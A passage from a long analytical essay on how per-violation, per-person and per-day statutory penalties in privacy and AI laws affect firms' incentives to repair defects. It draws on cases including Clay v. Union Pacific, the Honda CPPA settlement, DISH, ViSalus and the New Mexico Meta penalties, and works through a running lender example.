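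In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that claims accrue "with every scan or transmission". White Castle and its supporters had warned that adding $5,000 each time an employee clocked in could lead to "annihilative liability" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*). The state legislature responded in August 2024 with an amendment that treats a company's repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method as a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once.

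The legislature did not specify whether the new rule covered lawsuits already in progress. Three federal trial courts held that it did not. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed all three on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, Reginald Clay alleged that Union Pacific, a railroad, had required about 1,500 fingerprint scans. His claim alone was worth $7.5 million at $5,000 per scan, but it is worth at most $5,000 at one recovery per person.

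The ruling depended on whether the 2024 amendment changed a duty or a remedy. When legislators do not specify whether an amendment applies to pending cases, Illinois courts apply it to them if it changes procedures or remedies, but not if it changes people's rights and duties. The 2024 amendment changed the section on damages and left the section on employers' duties alone. The plaintiffs replied that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation, so the amendment erased existing liability. The Seventh Circuit answered that *Cothron* concerned only when a claim accrues, not what "violation" means when a court calculates damages. On this reading, the amendment left the number of violations unchanged and limited only how much money a person can recover for them. Illinois courts can disagree, because a federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind them.

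The amendment also reduced how much liability an employer avoids by stopping its violations. Suppose 100 workers each scan a finger four times a day, 22 days a month, and the employer lacks the required written consent. At $1,000 per scan, another month adds $8.8 million to its potential liability. At $1,000 per person, another month with two new hires adds only $2,000, because the existing workers have already been counted.

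With the 2% chance of a sanction from the lender example, the expected cost of another month falls from $176,000 to $40. If collecting the consents costs $5,000 and the cost of capital is 1% a month, waiting a month saves $50, so the employer waits. At a 3% chance it would collect them now, and the actual chance of a class action may well be higher. Still, for a firm with a stable workforce, the per-person rule works much like a lump sum. It gives the employer a reason to get consent before the first scan, but much less reason to stop once it has been scanning without consent.

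### How California counted Honda's violations

A 2025 settlement with the carmaker Honda shows how an agency calculates a fine from the number of violations. California's privacy statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it is intentional, adjusted for inflation (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025)). Californians can tell a company not to sell or share their personal data, and the company cannot require them to prove their identity first. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), Honda's online form required at least eight pieces of information, although Honda generally needed only two to find a customer in its database.

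Honda agreed to pay $632,500. The order assigns $382,500 of this to three groups totaling 153 consumers. Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* points out that this comes to exactly $2,500 per consumer, the maximum for an unintentional violation.

| Conduct | Consumers | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more information than necessary | 119 | $297,500 |
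| Refused a request because the consumer had not verified their identity | 20 | $50,000 |
| Made consumers confirm that they had authorized an agent | 14 | $35,000 |
| Rest of the fine | No count | $250,000 |

The order does not explain the remaining $250,000, but it describes two other practices without counting the consumers affected. Honda's cookie tool let visitors accept all advertising cookies with one click but required at least two to refuse them. Honda also could not produce contracts with the advertising companies that received its customers' data. These practices probably affected far more than 153 people, since Honda sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. At $2,500 per person, the fine for 100,000 people would have been $250 million. The remaining $250,000 comes to no more than $2.50 per person.

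The agency therefore counted violations per person for the practices that affected few people, but not for those that probably affected many. It also gave Honda 90 days to correct the forms and 180 days to add a "Reject All" button for cookies and confirm its advertising contracts. A firm that followed the order of these deadlines would start with the counted violations, which were not the most widespread ones, though the longer deadlines may reflect harder work. Honda did not admit liability, and a negotiated fine may not show how the agency would count violations at a hearing.

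### The argument that high-volume harms come first

Supporters of per-violation penalties can argue that the design makes firms repair the most widespread defects first. The argument has four premises.

1. The unit of violation is an affected person or act, so the count grows with the reach of the defect.
2. Each violation adds a similar amount to what the firm expects to pay.
3. The cost of a repair does not rise in proportion to the number of people affected.
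4. The firm can estimate the counts, and it ranks repairs by the penalties they avoid.

The firm therefore starts with the defects that affect the most people per dollar of repair. The order rule divides the expected monthly penalty by the repair cost c, so the firm ranks its defects by p·k·n/c, where n is the number of violations a month and k is the penalty for each. If p and k are the same for every defect, this is the same as ranking by n/c.

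A regulator who wanted to prevent as much harm as possible per dollar would instead rank the defects by h·n/c, where h is the harm from each violation. This ranking always matches the previous one if h is the same for every defect, and it can match when h varies a little. The two rankings disagree about the lender's missing notices and wrongful denials because each wrongful denial does so much more harm than a missing notice.

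The premise about repair costs fits software particularly well. Honda could correct one form for all its Californian customers, and xAI could disable a feature for a whole state. The premise fits past violations less well, because sending 10,000 overdue notices costs more than sending 20. The premise that each violation adds a similar amount to the penalty is less reliable, because courts can reduce very large totals. A firm that expects a reduction may care little about the last thousand violations.

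The argument for per-person penalties is strongest when two defects are of the same kind. Suppose a lender fails to send notices to 10,000 mortgage applicants and 200 business applicants, and both problems cost the same to fix. A per-person penalty gives the lender a reason to fix the mortgage notices first, which a fixed fine for each defective system would not. The agency only has to count the applicants who got no notice, without estimating how much each missing notice hurt them.

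### Rare severe harms

Some statutes do not count wrongful denials as violations at all, so the disagreement over them is worse than the lender example suggested. If each wrongful denial were a violation at Colorado's $20,000 maximum, the lender's 20 denials a month would add $8,000 to its expected penalty, and it would make the repair. But SB 26-189 mainly requires notices, explanations and records, and the legislature dropped the original act's general duty of reasonable care. A lender that refuses 20 people because of a faulty model may not have violated that statute if it sends each of them a correct explanation. Refused applicants can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human review, so ignoring those requests could be a violation. Discrimination law covers some of the other cases.

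One response is to charge more for severe violations. Suppose a legislature sets a penalty of $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for one that costs the victim a home or a large sum of money. Wrongful denials would then add $4,000 a month to the lender's expected penalty, twice what it saves by waiting, so the lender would repair them. Severity tiers can therefore prevent delay with a modest ratio of ten to one.

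Changing the order of the repairs is harder. There are 500 missing notices for every wrongful denial, so the lender repairs the denials first only if the penalty for each denial is more than 500 times the penalty for each missing notice. The order matters if the lender has only one team, which does $100,000 of work a month, because each repair then takes two months. The two defects cause $1.8 million of harm before the team has fixed both if it starts with the notices, and $1.2 million if it starts with the denials.

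Existing tiers have much smaller ratios. Colorado's rate for elderly victims is 2.5 times its ordinary rate, California's privacy rate for intentional violations is three times its ordinary rate, and Illinois's rate for intentional violations is five times its rate for negligent ones. These tiers also depend on the victim's age or the firm's state of mind, not on how much harm the violation did. Minnesota's legislators came closer to a severity tier by writing a separate statute for one serious harm, with a maximum penalty 25 times Colorado's ordinary rate.

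Judges and agencies can also adjust penalties for severity, because most of these figures are maximums. SB 53 requires penalties to depend on severity. Another Colorado penalty law, FindLaw's *§ 6-4-113. Civil penalties*, requires courts to consider the number of consumers affected alongside factors such as intent and concealment, instead of multiplying the penalty by that number. A judge applying such a rule could treat 20 lost homes as worse than 10,000 missing notices. But a deployer choosing between repairs has to guess how the judge will weigh the violations. The Honda settlement offers little guidance, since the agency charged the full unintentional rate for a form that had too many questions, and a far more harmful unintentional violation could not have carried a higher rate per person.

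A penalty tier based on intent can make a firm fix a defect sooner once it knows about it. At California's ordinary rate of $2,500, the lender's wrongful denials would add $1,000 a month to its expected penalty, and it would delay the repair. If continuing after discovery made the violations intentional, the rate would rise to $7,500 and the monthly cost to $3,000, enough to prompt the repair. But the same rule gives a firm a reason not to look for defects. Colorado's legislature made that strategy riskier when it extended some parts of its consumer act to reckless conduct, since a firm that deliberately avoids testing its system may be reckless.

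### Disputes over the count

Even a detailed definition of a violation leaves room for argument. Suppose someone in Minnesota opens a nudification website, downloads its app and enters one request, which produces four images. A prosecutor might count one access, one download and four uses, for a maximum penalty of $3 million. The operator might answer that all of this was one use, with a maximum of $500,000. If each request counts as one use, the operator can also lower its count by producing more images per request, without reducing the harm.

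Doubt about what counts as one violation does not necessarily weaken the incentive to repair a widespread defect. In the example of the lender's missing notices, at $1,000 per violation, a court might treat the whole defect as one violation. Another month of delay would then add nothing to the expected penalty, but it would add $200,000 if the court counted each person as a violation. Waiting saves the lender $2,000, so it still makes the repair if it thinks the chance of a per-person count is above 1%. Another month of wrongful denials adds only $400 even on a per-person count, so doubt further weakens an already weak incentive to fix them.

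The doubt has more effect on what a firm spends on lawyers. If the lender has failed to send 10,000 notices, persuading a court to count one violation would reduce its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1,000. Heyes's point that firms may fight a penalty instead of cleaning up applies especially here, because one legal argument can remove almost the whole amount. The unit can also change after the violations have happened, as it did in Illinois. An employer that held out from 2023 until the *Clay* decision ended up facing a much smaller claim, while one that settled soon after *Cothron* bargained under the threat of a per-scan award.

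### Violations that nobody records

A per-violation penalty depends on how many violations someone can prove. The Honda order counts "at least" 119 people who gave too much information, all of whom had completed the form. People who saw eight required fields and gave up aren't counted because they submitted no request, although the form obstructed them the most. The count also covers only 85 days, from July 1 to September 23, 2023, while the order's general period runs for 690 days. If Honda had received requests at the same rate and handled them the same way throughout, the count would have been about 1,240 and the corresponding fine about $3.1 million.

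Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of violations without the firm's records. For example, researchers could estimate how many sexualized images an AI tool had produced on a social media site because users posted the images there. Outsiders can't do the same for loan refusals, which only the lender and the applicant see.

Deployers have considerable control over this evidence. A lender that doesn't record which decisions its tool influenced makes it harder for an attorney general to prove 10,000 violations. Colorado's record-keeping duty should discourage this, but how much again depends on what counts as one violation. If a court treats a missing set of records as one violation, the maximum penalty is $20,000, while the records might have proved a month of missing notices, with a maximum penalty of $200 million. A lender that considered only these figures would rather lose the records.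 If the court instead counts a missing record for each applicant, the two maximums are equal, and the attorney general could use the lender's loan applications to count the violations.

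## How courts cut very large per-violation totals

When a firm commits thousands or millions of violations, multiplying the count by the statutory rate can produce a total that exceeds what the firm could pay or what the harm could justify, and judges often order much less. A judge can choose a lower rate where the statute sets only a maximum, but usually needs a constitutional reason to go below a statutory minimum. None of the four main decisions discussed here concerns AI, but in each a company repeated one kind of violation across a very large number of people, as happens with a faulty model.

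### One failure with 223,000 victims

Australian Clinical Labs, a large pathology company, bought the assets of a smaller one, Medlab, in December 2021. Medlab's computers had weak security, and within about two months hackers had stolen health and financial records, which later appeared on the dark web. In *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (Halley, 2025), Australia's Federal Court found a separate violation for each of 223,000 people. At A$2.22 million per violation, the maximum penalty was A$495 billion. The court ordered the company to pay A$4.2 million for these violations, which is about A$19 per person and less than the maximum for two violations.

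The company and the privacy regulator had agreed on the sum, so Halley only had to decide whether it fell within an acceptable range. Halley accepted it partly because all 223,000 violations arose from a single course of conduct, the failure to secure Medlab's systems. The course-of-conduct doctrine lets a judge consider that many violations share a cause, but it does not reduce the count or cap the penalty. Halley also considered the company's cooperation, its clean record and the absence of deliberate misconduct or financial gain, and checked that the total was not "oppressively severe".

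The doctrine applies well to AI defects because a lender whose software never sends a required notice can argue that its 10,000 violations a month all have one cause.

Australian Clinical Labs also committed two violations that the court did not count by victim. It failed to assess the breach properly within 30 days, and it took 24 days to notify the regulator after learning that the data was online, when two or three would have been enough. It paid A$800,000 for each, or 36% of the maximum, but less than 0.001% of the maximum for failing to protect the data. Discounts for volume therefore make one-off violations, such as the lender's missing compliance document, relatively more expensive.

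### Harm or ability to pay

DISH Network, a US satellite television company, was responsible for about 66 million unlawful sales calls, many of them made by retailers working for it. The maximum penalty was $10,000 per call, or $660 billion in total. The trial judge awarded $280 million, or about $4 per call. In *United States v. DISH Network L.L.C.* (Easterbrook, 2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld the count but rejected the award because of how the judge had calculated it.

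The judge had set the award at 20% of DISH's annual profits. Under the federal trade statute, judges must consider a firm's ability to pay, but only alongside other factors such as culpability and past conduct, and some of the other laws in the case did not mention it. Easterbrook wrote that a court should start from the harm and then multiply it, because many violations go unpunished. The parties later agreed on $210 million, according to the Justice Department, or about $3.18 per call.

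Each additional call increases a penalty set as a multiple of harm but not one set as a share of profits, so the two methods give a firm different incentives to stop. The harm-based method resembles the ideal fine that Polinsky and Shavell recommend, in which the multiplier is one divided by the chance of a sanction.

A multiplier that is too low can still lead a lender to fix the more harmful violation first. Suppose a court would charge the lender three times the harm, and wrongful denials counted as violations. With a 2% chance of a sanction, another month of missing notices would add $6,000 to the expected penalty, and another month of wrongful denials would add $24,000. Both amounts exceed the $2,000 the lender saves by waiting, so it would make both repairs, starting with the denials.

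DISH also argued that its failure to coordinate do-not-call lists with its retailers was one continuing violation, which the statute counts by the day. Ten years at $10,000 a day would come to only $36.5 million. The court rejected this because the rule prohibited the calls, not the lack of coordination. A deployer that described thousands of missing notices as one continuing software fault would probably lose the same argument if its statute required a notice to each applicant.

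### Constitutional limits on the total

The judge in the DISH case could choose a low rate because the statutes set maximums, but the judge in a case against ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, had to apply a minimum. ViSalus had used an automated system to call former customers with recorded messages, without the required written consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act entitles people to at least $500 for each such call, and a jury counted 1,850,440 calls, for a total of $925,220,000. These are damages for the people called, as in the Illinois biometric cases. The act also covers artificial voices, so it likely applies to deployers that use AI voices for sales calls.

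ViSalus did not dispute the $500 rate but argued that the total violated due process, a constitutional guarantee that courts read as a limit on extreme awards as well as on unfair procedures. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (Tallman, 2022), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount per violation is not. The test, from a 1919 Supreme Court case about railroad fares, is whether an award is so harsh that it is clearly unreasonable and "wholly disproportioned to the offense".

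To apply the test, the trial court had to consider the amount per victim, the total, the nature and persistence of the violations, the defendant's culpability, awards in similar cases, whether the violations were substantive or technical, and any other circumstances. Ability to pay is not a separate factor. Tallman stressed that a total would fail the test "only very rarely", partly because Congress could have limited totals under this act but had not. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also sent back a case in which the trial judge had reduced a $91 million award, because the judge had relied on cases about punitive damages set by juries, according to Inside Class Actions (2024).

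The Ninth Circuit left the trial court to decide whether to reduce ViSalus's total, and by how much. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, reports that the trial court postponed the constitutional question in February 2024 and told the parties to invite claims first. The court thought a constitutional problem unlikely if no more than 15% of the money was claimed, and it might then return the rest to ViSalus. At 15%, ViSalus would pay about $139 million, but each further call would still add an average of $75 to what it paid.

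Appeals courts disagree about whether a very large total can itself violate due process. In the DISH case, the Seventh Circuit said it could not evaluate the $660 billion maximum separately from the penalty per violation, and that DISH could not complain about a total that was high only because it had broken the law so often. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that other appeals courts have also suggested only the amount per violation matters. But the Eighth Circuit has held that totals of this kind violate due process, according to JD Supra. That court is now hearing xAI's appeal over Minnesota's penalty of up to $500,000 per use. The Supreme Court declined to review the ViSalus decision in 2023, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

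A separate constitutional rule bars excessive fines. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The rule covers payments to a government but not damages paid to private victims, so ViSalus could not rely on it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, relied on it in New Mexico.

The state had sued Meta over misleading statements about privacy and content moderation. A jury found 26 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in the state, which produced 43,899,725 violations. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Judge Francis Mathew ruled in October 2026 that the violations justified the full $5,000 each, or about $219.5 billion, but reduced the total to $25 billion. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and Meta for no more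 than $3.45 billion. The penalty equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) put at about $60 billion.

Meta's best argument on appeal may be about how violations were counted rather than about the Constitution. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes Peter Ormerod, a law professor who thinks the ruling is most vulnerable because the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw the statements. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, objected to counting the same person repeatedly. If each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents counted once, the maximum would be $10.5 billion, less than half of what Mathew imposed. An appeal is also risky for Meta, because the penalty carries 15% annual interest, or about $10.3 million a day. If Meta lost after four years, it would owe another $15 billion.

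### Whether the next violation still adds to the penalty

| Case | Violations | Total at the statutory rate | Court's award | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Clinical Labs, data protection | 223,000 | A$495 billion | A$4.2 million | A$19 |
| DISH | 66 million | $660 billion | $280 million (vacated; $210 million agreed later) | $4 (later $3) |
| ViSalus | 1,850,440 | $925 million | $925 million (vacated) | $500 (vacated) |
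| Meta, privacy | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion | $25 billion | $570 |

These averages do not show how much one more violation would have added to the penalty. If a court lowers the rate per violation, each further violation adds the average amount. The lender sends its missing notices at any rate above $10 per violation, so Meta's average would be more than enough to make it send them, and DISH's would be too low. But if a court picks a total that seems tolerable, and would have picked the same total for somewhat more violations, the next violation adds nothing.

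To a firm that expects the second approach, the law works as if it had a cap of unknown size. Let k be the penalty per violation, n the number of violations so far and T the largest total that the court will accept. Another violation adds k only if the total so far, k·n, is still below T. If p is the chance of a sanction, the marginal penalty is therefore

p·k·Pr(T > k·n),

where Pr(T > k·n) is the chance, in the firm's estimate, that the court's limit is higher than the total so far.

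Suppose the lender faces $1,000 per missing notice and thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $50 million. Its 10,000 violations in the first month add up to $10 million on paper. On average, each has a 90% chance of falling below the limit, so the month adds $9 million to the expected award if the lender is sanctioned. With a 2% chance of a sanction, that adds $180,000 to the expected penalty. Each month after that adds $40,000 less than the one before, down to $20,000 in the fifth, which is still ten times what the lender saves by waiting. The sixth month adds nothing.

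Expecting a cut therefore does little to weaken a deployer's incentive to repair a new defect, but it can remove the incentive to repair an old one. A lender that discovers the missing notices after 50,000 people have gone without them has no reason to hurry the repair, even though the defect is as widespread as ever. Deployers often discover defects late, as Wells Fargo's eight-year error suggests.

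A limit on totals can also change which defect a firm repairs first. At Colorado's maximum of $20,000 per violation, the missing notices would reach $50 million on paper in about a week. After that, another month of missing notices would add nothing to the expected penalty, while another month of wrongful denials would add almost $8,000 if each counted as a violation. The lender would then repair the denials and leave the notices. An uncut per-violation penalty encourages the reverse. This assumes the court sets a separate total for each defect. If it sets one total for everything the lender did wrong, the missing notices alone would reach the limit and the denials would add nothing.

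### Settlements, volume and uncertainty

Defenders of per-violation penalties can reply that most firms settle, and that the statutory total affects how much they settle for. Klotz, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, complains that large statutory totals put defendants under "tremendous pressure" to settle even when they caused little harm. TCPAWorld's *VISION?* (2025), a law firm's blog post, compares two settlements over text messages that companies kept sending after people asked them to stop. VisionWorks, an eyewear chain, paid $31.62 for each of about 83,000 people, and Kaiser, a healthcare company, paid $143 for each of 73,327.

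Both amounts are far below the usual maximum of $500 per violation for such claims, but above the $10 at which the lender would send its notices. The blog's per-person comparison also suggests that lawyers bargain partly by the number of victims. If so, each additional victim raises the price of settling, even where a court would have cut the total. But the two settlements differed on seemingly similar facts, so that price is hard for a deployer to predict.

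Judges also consider the number of violations. Halley's first reason for treating the Australian violations as grave was that they were "extensive and significant". Two New Mexico cases against Meta under the same consumer statute allow a rough comparison. In the second, a child-safety case described in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury counted affected users under 18 and found 75,000 violations. It imposed the full $5,000 for each, or $375 million, although the state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

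The privacy case had 585 times as many violations as the other case, but its penalty was only 67 times as large. The two cases involved different conduct, so the number of violations cannot explain the whole difference in penalties.

A better test would compare two firms with the same failing but very different numbers of victims. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*, a law firm's summary, reports that when the Australian Clinical Labs decision came out, the regulator was also pursuing the health insurer Medibank and the telecommunications company Optus over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people. At A$19 per person, each would owe about A$180 million. A much smaller penalty for similar conduct would suggest that additional victims add little to the penalty once a court finds a single course of conduct.

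Uncertainty about how much a court will cut the total can deter violations, much as uncertainty about how many violations it will count does. At $1,000 per violation, the lender would send its missing notices if it thought there was slightly more than a 1% chance that a court would impose the full rate. Tallman's warning that courts should rarely cut totals makes a chance of that size plausible, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

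New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price, but the shares were trading 2% higher after the ruling was announced, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Investors may have expected a reduction on appeal, but the price is weak evidence of what they thought about the penalty because Meta was also due to report its quarterly earnings that afternoon.

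A firm's conduct after it discovers a violation may affect the penalty more than another thousand victims would. Halley accepted a low penalty partly because nobody had broken the law deliberately. Mathew, by contrast, found that Facebook had kept making its promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. A deployer that knowingly leaves a defect in place gives a judge a reason to cut the total less. Even a small difference could be enough to prompt a repair. With a 2% chance of a sanction, the lender would fix either the missing notices or the wrongful denials if it expected each month of knowing delay to add more than $100,000 to the final penalty.

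## Penalties for each day a violation continues

A legislature can avoid very large total penalties by setting them per day instead of per victim. At $1,000 a day, a violation that lasts a year costs at most $365,000, however many people it affects. DISH unsuccessfully asked for a per-day count in the case over its sales calls.

Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. SCM Corp* (1987) summarizes a ruling that penalties under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, can cover days before the government gives notice. The court also required the government to prove each day of a continuing violation. An agency that counts days therefore needs evidence of when the violation began and ended, but it doesn't need a list of victims.

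### What a day measures

Counting days is a good way to measure harm that lasts as long as its cause. A judge's opinion in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States ex rel. EPA v. Hill Petroleum Co* (1987) gives an old example from property law, in which someone diverts water from one piece of land to another and the wrong continues until the water returns to its course.

Counting days is a poor way to set penalties when violations affect different numbers of people. Suppose an employer uses two hiring tools without the legally required audits. One screens 10 applicants a day and the other screens 10,000. At $1,500 a day for each tool, the penalty is $150 per applicant for the first and 15 cents for the second. If the audits cost the same, the employer has no financial reason to start with the tool that screens more people.

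A firm may also be able to reduce the days counted without reducing the number of victims. If the law counts only days on which the employer uses the tool, the employer can save up applications and screen them once a week. That cuts the count from about 260 working days a year to 52, and the maximum penalty from $390,000 to $78,000, while the tool still screens every applicant.

An advantage of daily penalties is that they can apply before anyone is hurt. New York State's law on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, with a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. An operator without a procedure can owe money from the first day, whereas a penalty per injured user would start only after an injury. But the maximum is the same however many users a service has, so it comes to $300 a day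 per user for a service with 50 users and 0.3 cents for one with 5 million.

### Daily rates in AI laws

Under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021), some violations accrue by day and others by candidate. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of this rule is a separate violation. The employer must also notify each candidate who lives in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and each missing notice is a separate violation.

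The statute allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets the actual fines, which are higher for employers that default.

| Violation | Fine | Fine on default |
|---|---|---|
| First | $375 | $500 |
| Second | $1,350 | $1,500 |
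| Third and later | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The schedule defines a repeat as a violation within two years of the same employer's earlier one, and refers to admissions, findings of guilt and settlements. If only violations from a previous case count as earlier ones, each day in an employer's first case costs $375, and a year of daily use costs $136,875. If the second day counts as a second violation and the third as a third, the year costs $546,225. The statute supports the higher figure, because it sets a minimum of $500 for every violation after the first day.

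Fines for missing notices can be far larger than fines for using an unaudited tool. An employer that screens 10,000 city residents in a month without notifying them could owe nearly $15 million, compared with $44,000 for using an unaudited tool on all 30 days.

Texas gives judges more discretion over daily penalties. Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. The penalty for a continued violation is between $2,000 and $40,000 a day. A judge could set a higher daily penalty for a defect with 10,000 victims than for one with ten, but the penalty section lists no factors for choosing the amount.

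The range of daily rates is wide enough to change a deployer's decision. If the Texas rates applied to the lender's $200,000 repairs and the chance of a sanction were 2%, waiting another month would add $1,200 to the expected penalty at the minimum rate and $24,000 at the maximum. Waiting saves the lender $2,000, so it would delay the repairs at the minimum rate and make them at the maximum.

The Texas act also leaves some doubt about when the count starts. A firm is liable if it commits a violation and does not cure it within 60 days of official notice, but the act does not specify whether the daily penalty then covers the days before the notice. If a violation had already lasted 400 days by then, counting those days could increase the penalty by as much as $16 million.

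California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that produce generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must mark the content their systems make and offer a free tool for detecting it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. For a company just above the size threshold, that is about half a cent per user per day.

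### Daily penalties in federal bills

The daily fines proposed in Congress are much larger, but they are aimed at developers. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing program and prohibit them from releasing a model unless they did. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation. The bill uses "deploy" to mean release by the developer, so a bank that only used the model would not be fined. The bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (LegisLetter, 2025) lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day.

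Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24, 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz, Warner and a third Democrat, Andy Kim, tried to force a Senate vote on the bill. As of October 8, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

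Two other bills also set penalties by the day. Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for failing to register their most advanced models and share them with the National Security Agency before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary (2026). A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour within seven days of learning about it. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's summary of that bill. All four bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

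| Law or bill | Daily amount | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, unaudited hiring tool | Up to $1,500 | Up to $44,000 |
| Texas AI act | $2,000 to $40,000 | $60,000 to $1.2 million |
| California AI Transparency Act | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| New York State companion law | Up to $15,000 | Up to $450,000 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation | Up to $7.5 million per violation |
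| Warner bill | At least $100,000 | At least $3 million |
| House incident-reporting bill | Up to $2 million | Up to $60 million |

Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum of $1 million a day would apply equally to a developer that hid a dangerous model and one that supplied its test materials a day late. A judge could reduce the Schatz–Warner penalty for the late developer, but could not normally go below Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum.

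Warner's fine would accrue while the model "remains available". This works for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. But a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so the fine would continue whatever the developer does. The threat of an endless daily fine may still deter a developer from publishing a model in the first place.

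### Multiplying people by days

A penalty can grow with both the number of people affected and the number of days the violation continues. California's Delete Act lets residents use one state website to ask every registered data broker (a company that sells information about people it doesn't deal with directly) to delete their data. A broker that fails to delete the data as required owes $200 per request per day. In Texas, a company that fails to notify people about a data breach owes up to $100 per person per day, capped at $250,000 per breach.

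Suppose 100 deletion requests become overdue every day and a broker handles none of them. It owes $20,000 for the first day. By the 30th day, 3,000 requests are overdue, and that day alone costs $600,000. If n requests become overdue each day and the rate is k, the total after T days is

k·n·T(T + 1)/2.

The penalty comes to $9.3 million after 30 days and $36.6 million after 60. Doubling the delay almost quadruples the penalty because the broker keeps paying for old requests while new ones accumulate.

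The main advantage of this design is that it gives a firm a reason to help people it has already failed. Suppose the broker repairs its software on the 30th day, so that no more requests become overdue, but ignores the 3,000 that already are. A flat penalty per person would stop growing, but under the Delete Act the broker would keep accruing $600,000 a day in penalties until it deleted the data covered by those requests.

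The same applies to the lender's missing notices. After a month, 10,000 applicants have not received theirs. If the penalty were $1 a day for each missing notice, waiting another month would add $300,000 to the potential penalty and $6,000 to the expected one. At $1 a notice, clearing the backlog would cost $10,000, and delaying that expense by a month would save only $100, so the lender sends the notices even though the daily penalty rate is tiny.

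Multiplying people by days measures harm well if each person's loss grows with time, as it may for someone who doesn't know that thieves have their data. It measures a one-time loss less well. It also weights high-volume harms as heavily as a flat per-person penalty does.

Under the Texas limit, penalties for large breaches soon stop growing. At the maximum rate, the penalty reaches the $250,000 limit on the first day if a company owes notices to 2,500 people, but takes 250 days to reach it if the company owes them to ten.

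### Counting a violation once a year

Texas took nearly the opposite approach in SB 1188, a 2025 law on electronic health records that also requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Injunctive Relief; Civil Penalty* (2025) sets a maximum of $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one, "regardless of how long the violation continues during that year". A higher tier has a maximum of $250,000.

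Because SB 1188 sets its penalties per year, a clinic that discovers a violation in February has no reason under the rule to correct it before December, unless the chance of a sanction rises in the meantime. Continuing into January adds another year's penalty. With a 2% chance of a sanction, a knowing violation adds only $500 a year to the expected penalty. At a 1% monthly cost of capital, the clinic would indefinitely postpone any repair that costs more than about $4,000. The Texas AI act allows up to $14.6 million for a violation that continues for a year, 584 times the $25,000 that SB 1188 allows for a knowing one.

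If a court treated each patient who did not learn about the AI as a separate violation, a busy clinic's penalty would still grow with every new patient, and the annual rule would only prevent the court from also multiplying it by the number of days.

### What happened under Local Law 144

New York City's experience is the best available evidence on how a daily penalty affects AI deployers. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites for audits and notices in late 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found published audits for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13.

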